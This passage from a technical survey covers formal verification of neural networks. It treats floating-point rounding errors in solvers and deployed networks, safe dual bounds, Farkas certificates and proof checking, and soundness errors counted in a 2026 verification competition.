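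Robustness proofs must show that a property holds for every input. Some properties also require that something exists for each input. For example, Akinwande and colleagues require that for every starting state there is a time at which the system reaches its goal. An ordinary verification LP searches for one point that violates the property. Here, a violation is a starting state from which the system does not reach its goal at any time, so the LP would have to check all the times at once.

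If there are only finitely many time steps, splitting the starting states can help. Suppose a vehicle starts between 0 and 2 metres, moves forward 1 metre per step, and has to be between 2 and 3 metres at some step. No single step works for every starting point. But vehicles that start between 0 and 1 metres are all in that range after two steps, and those that start between 1 and 2 metres are all there after one, so each half is an ordinary verification problem with a fixed step.

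When y is continuous, one can prove that a suitable y exists for every x by choosing a rule that computes y from x. For example, suppose the property is that for every x in [−1, 1] there is a y in [−1, 1] with |x + y| ≤ 0.5. No fixed y works for all x, but the rule y = −x does, and checking it involves only x. If a rule fails, the property may still hold, because another rule may work.

### The problem classes compared

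| Problem class | Obstacle for an LP | Substitute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off choices | The graph of a ReLU is not convex | Triangles, followed by 0-1 variables or splitting | Up to 2^n cases |
| ℓ2 balls | A ball has no flat faces | Dual norms and bounds derived from SDPs | Loose bounds in hidden layers, or large matrices |
| Training | Unknown weights multiply unknown activations | Gradient descent on the bound | No guarantee of finding the best weights |
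| Smooth activations | The graph is a curve | Tangents, chords and shifted lines | Splitting reduces the error but never removes it |
| Products of variables | The graph is a saddle | McCormick inequalities | Error of up to a quarter of the product of the widths |
| Attention | Products, exponentials and a division share inputs | Linear bounds for each operation, or exact softmax bounds | Full proofs mainly for small models |
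| Non-linear properties | The property itself is curved | Extra layers that compute the property | Additional relaxation error |
| Feedback loops | Network and dynamics affect each other repeatedly | One graph containing every time step | Graph size and error grow with the number of steps |
| Word substitutions | The inputs are separate points | Weighted averages of word vectors | Proofs can fail on blends that are not words |
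| Rotations and camera movements | The inputs lie on a curve | Many small boxes, or a generator network | Thousands of boxes, or proofs only for generated images |
| Probabilities | An LP ignores how likely a point is | Adding up proved regions, or sampling | Too many regions, or a chance of error |
| "For every x there is a y" | Each x may need a different y | Splitting, or a fixed rule for y | A failed proof may only mean that the rule was poor |

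## Rounding errors in solvers and in deployed networks

The proofs in the earlier sections hold for exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding can change each result by up to about 6 parts in 100 million. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, which reduces the error to about 1 part in 10¹⁶. Even errors this small can make a proof wrong, whether they occur in the LP solver, the verifier's own arithmetic or the deployed network.

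### Three small examples

LP solvers accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly, typically by up to about 10⁻⁶. Usually this only causes false alarms. For example, no input of the small network gives y ≥ 2.0000005, but a solver may accept x1 = 1 and y = 2 as a solution. Running the network on that input reveals the mistake.

Small violations of the dual constraints are more dangerous because they can make the solver stop before it reaches the optimum. Suppose a verifier needs the maximum of 2.4 + 10⁻⁷·t, where t lies between 0 and 10⁷. The coefficient of t is below the solver's tolerance, so the solver may leave t at 0 and report 2.4. The true maximum is 3.4, so the verifier would wrongly accept the claim that the quantity never exceeds 2.5.

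A verifier that uses backward passes has no solver tolerance, but it still rounds. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would store two upper bounds of 1.252 as 1.25 each and add them to get 2.50, when the correct sum is 2.504. A bound of 2.5 would again appear to hold.

The deployed network also rounds, so its result can depend on the order of the additions. The 64-bit format can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, but no number between them. If a program computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 from left to right, it rounds away each 1 and returns 2⁵³. If it adds the two ones first, it returns the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. A CPU and a GPU, or two versions of the same software, may add the same numbers in different orders.

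### Safe bounds from approximate multipliers

By weak duality, a verifier can get a valid bound without trusting the solver. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed how to do this despite rounding. Take an LP that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with every variable x_j between finite limits l_j and u_j. For any non-negative multipliers p, let r = c − Aᵀp. This is the part of the objective that the multipliers fail to reproduce. Then

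c·x = p·Ax + r·x ≥ p·b + Σ min(r_j·l_j, r_j·u_j).

The last sum corrects for the error when the multipliers slightly violate the dual constraints. The program evaluates the right-hand side with directed rounding, which rounds each step in the direction that keeps the final bound valid. For a lower bound, the program rounds the final result down.

In the example with t, the leftover coefficient is 10⁻⁷ and t can be as large as 10⁷. The correction is therefore 1, which raises the upper bound from 2.4 to the true maximum of 3.4. When the variables have narrower ranges, the correction is much smaller. On the small network, the exact multipliers for the two triangle inequalities are both 1. If the solver returns 0.999 instead, the inequalities give 0.999·(h1 + h2) ≤ 0.999·(x1 + 2) ≤ 2.997. The remaining 0.001·(h1 + h2) is at most 0.004, because neither output exceeds 2. The bound on y is therefore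 3.001 instead of 3.

This calculation takes far less work than solving the LP. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* gives a more general bound that also covers variables without finite limits, but such variables require extra conditions on the multipliers. Every variable in a verification LP has finite limits, so the two bounds coincide.

Another option is to repair the multipliers. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* uses a projection and a shift to make an approximate dual solution exactly feasible, and reuses information across the branch-and-bound tree. This is faster than solving an exact LP for every case.

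MILP solvers need protection from rounding errors because they use LP bounds to discard cases, and one wrong bound can make them discard the only counterexample. Neumaier and Shcherbina give a problem on which many leading solvers failed, even though its coefficients and solution were all small integers. Their corrections guarantee that the search loses no solution if every variable has rigorous limits of reasonable size.

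Directed rounding works for backward passes too. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, offers floating-point soundness on CPUs. However, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) also describes a significant gap between verifiers' soundness in theory and in practice.

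### Certificates for impossible cases

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a verifier's report that none exists needs another kind of evidence. For an LP, Farkas' lemma provides it: a system Ax ≥ b has no solution exactly when some non-negative multipliers p give Aᵀp = 0 and p·b > 0. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding them cancels every variable and leaves a false statement, such as 0 ≥ 1.

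In the small network with both ReLUs on, y = 2·x1. A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5, while x1 is at most 1. The certificate combines three inequalities:

| Inequality | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2.5 | 1 | y ≥ 2.5 |
| 2·x1 − y ≥ 0 | 1 | 2·x1 − y ≥ 0 |
| −x1 ≥ −1 | 2 | −2·x1 ≥ −2 |
| Sum | | 0 ≥ 0.5 |

The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 prove that this case contains no counterexample. Anyone can check them with exact fractions, without knowing how the solver found them.

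A complete proof needs a certificate for every case that the verifier closed. The earlier branching tree for this network had three such cases, and the table covers the last one. The checker must also confirm that the three cases cover the whole input box and that any derived bounds, such as h2 ≤ 2 in the case z1 ≤ 0, are valid. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how Marabou stores such a bound in the proof tree with the multipliers that justify it.

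A Marabou certificate combines the network's equations into one expression that should equal zero but is negative for all values within the variables' limits. The variables do not have to cancel exactly, so small errors in the multipliers are often harmless. In the table above, replacing the 2 with 1.999 gives 0.001·x1 ≥ 0.501, which is still impossible because x1 is at most 1.

### What proofs cost

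*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added this mechanism to Marabou, along with a separate checker. The checker failed to derive a contradiction for only 77 leaves of the proof trees. Such failures reveal cases that the verifier had closed without a valid certificate. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof production starts, so a bug there could go unnoticed.

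Checking one certificate takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and with the length of the fractions. The number of certificates is a larger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

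Researchers are trying to make proofs shorter and checkers more trustworthy. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) puts certificates into a standard form that makes proof logs more compact but still exactly checkable. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), one worked example needs only one node with two derived bounds. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program that could itself contain errors, so another group wrote one in the theorem prover Imandra and proved it correct there.

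A checked certificate removes the need to trust the solver's tolerances or the verifier's rounding, but it is still a proof about the network in exact arithmetic.

### Why bounding the exact output is not enough

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which means bounding the output in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output that the deployed network computes. They tested several well-known verifiers and found that all of them could be made to give wrong results about a deployed network, even with careful outward rounding.

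A verifier that rounds outward can still miss the deployed program's result if the two add numbers in different orders. Consider the sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1. If the verifier adds the two ones first, its interval contains only the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, but a deployed program that adds from left to right returns 2⁵³. If the verifier also adds from left to right, its interval is [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which contains both values. The verifier is therefore safe here only if its calculation accounts for the order that the deployed program uses, and that order may be unknown or may vary between runs.

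Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. The car-parts company Continental (2026) has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations.

Rounding errors seem to pose little danger at ordinary perturbation radii for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. It uses the Lipschitz test from the section on round perturbation sets, which multiplies the ℓ2 radius by a bound on the network's sensitivity. This bound usually overestimates the true sensitivity, but the excess does not always absorb the rounding errors. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from certified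 test images found none.

An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger, which changes the result. Murray modified the three networks in this way, lowering the accuracy of each by less than two percentage points. At the standard radii, the search then refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of the certified images), 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds, because the search could have missed others. The certifier could not detect the change, since the modified networks behave almost identically to the originals in exact arithmetic.

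### Including the network's own rounding

One remedy is to bound how far the deployed output can move from the exact one, and require a correspondingly larger margin. Murray's certifier runs the deployed network on the original input and measures its margin. It then checks that

margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where L bounds the margin's sensitivity. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. Both are necessary because the sensitivity bound applies only to exact arithmetic. The argument has to go from the measured margin to the exact one, move to the altered input, and then return to floating-point arithmetic.

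The certifier calculates the errors layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds rounding errors of its own. For a weighted sum of n terms, the new error is at most about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. This bound holds for any order of addition. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

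Murray compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that can account for floating-point rounding. ERAN used DeepPoly bounds. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and each method proved robust.

| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
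| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The measurements come from running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic to find the size of the 32-bit errors. Using these measurements recovers more than half of the loss on CIFAR-10. The comparison favours DeepPoly because it had to certify a smaller set of perturbations and its 32-bit column leaves out some of the rounding. Its results still collapse on three datasets because it adds a rounding allowance at each multiplication, and these allowances accumulate through the layers.

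CIFAR-10 is difficult because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and its inputs are large compared with the perturbation radius. The share of certified images fell by 27.2 percentage points for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.16 for an EMNIST network with the same architecture.

Murray's method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network. But all the networks in the table were trained to keep their sensitivity low, and the Lipschitz test is very loose without such training. The guarantees also do not cover some hardware, such as accelerators that merge several operations. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so n·u is 1.5 at that precision, and the error in the first layer could exceed the result.

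A MILP can include rounding as well. If e bounds the rounding error of a weighted sum, the equality z = Wh + b becomes two linear inequalities,

Wh + b − e ≤ z ≤ Wh + b + e.

In the small network, rounding can affect z1, z2 and y. If each error is at most e, y is at most 2 + 3e, so the original property still holds for any e up to about 0.16. In 32-bit arithmetic, e is around 10⁻⁷. In a large network with a narrow margin, smaller errors can break the property. FMIPVerify, a 2024 MILP verifier that is sound for floating-point execution, has so far handled only small networks. Murray notes that its tests used images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

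The most literal approach is to translate the network into C and analyse the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight program verifiers on 912 such problems. Without special models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe. No tool correctly proved more than 76 properties in any configuration, and most runs ended without an answer.

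### Counting errors in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it harder to tell which verifier is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could change the problem. In the small network, y never exceeds 2.0001 within the input box. If a counterexample could leave the box by 10⁻⁴, then x1 = 1.0001 would give y = 2.0002. One tool could prove the property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct.

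In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the original constraints exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment on a CPU. If the output also met the constraints exactly, the counterexample was valid and could count against tools that had reported a proof. If the output missed them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the result did not count against other tools. The fixed environment makes the decision repeatable, although another computer might still give a different result in borderline cases.

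The organisers counted these errors in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks built from 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generators |
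| CORA | 1 | A network built from a 3-SAT formula |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, even if the property was false, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. SobolBox, by contrast, sometimes reports a proof based on sampling, a method its developer describes as unsound.

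The counts can also miss false proofs. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is penalized only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT received full points for its 200 vision-transformer proofs, although no other tool proved more than 123 of those properties. No other tool found a counterexample either, so the scoring doesn't establish whether the other 77 proofs are correct.

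SoundnessBench addresses this problem with networks built to contain counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues also want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.
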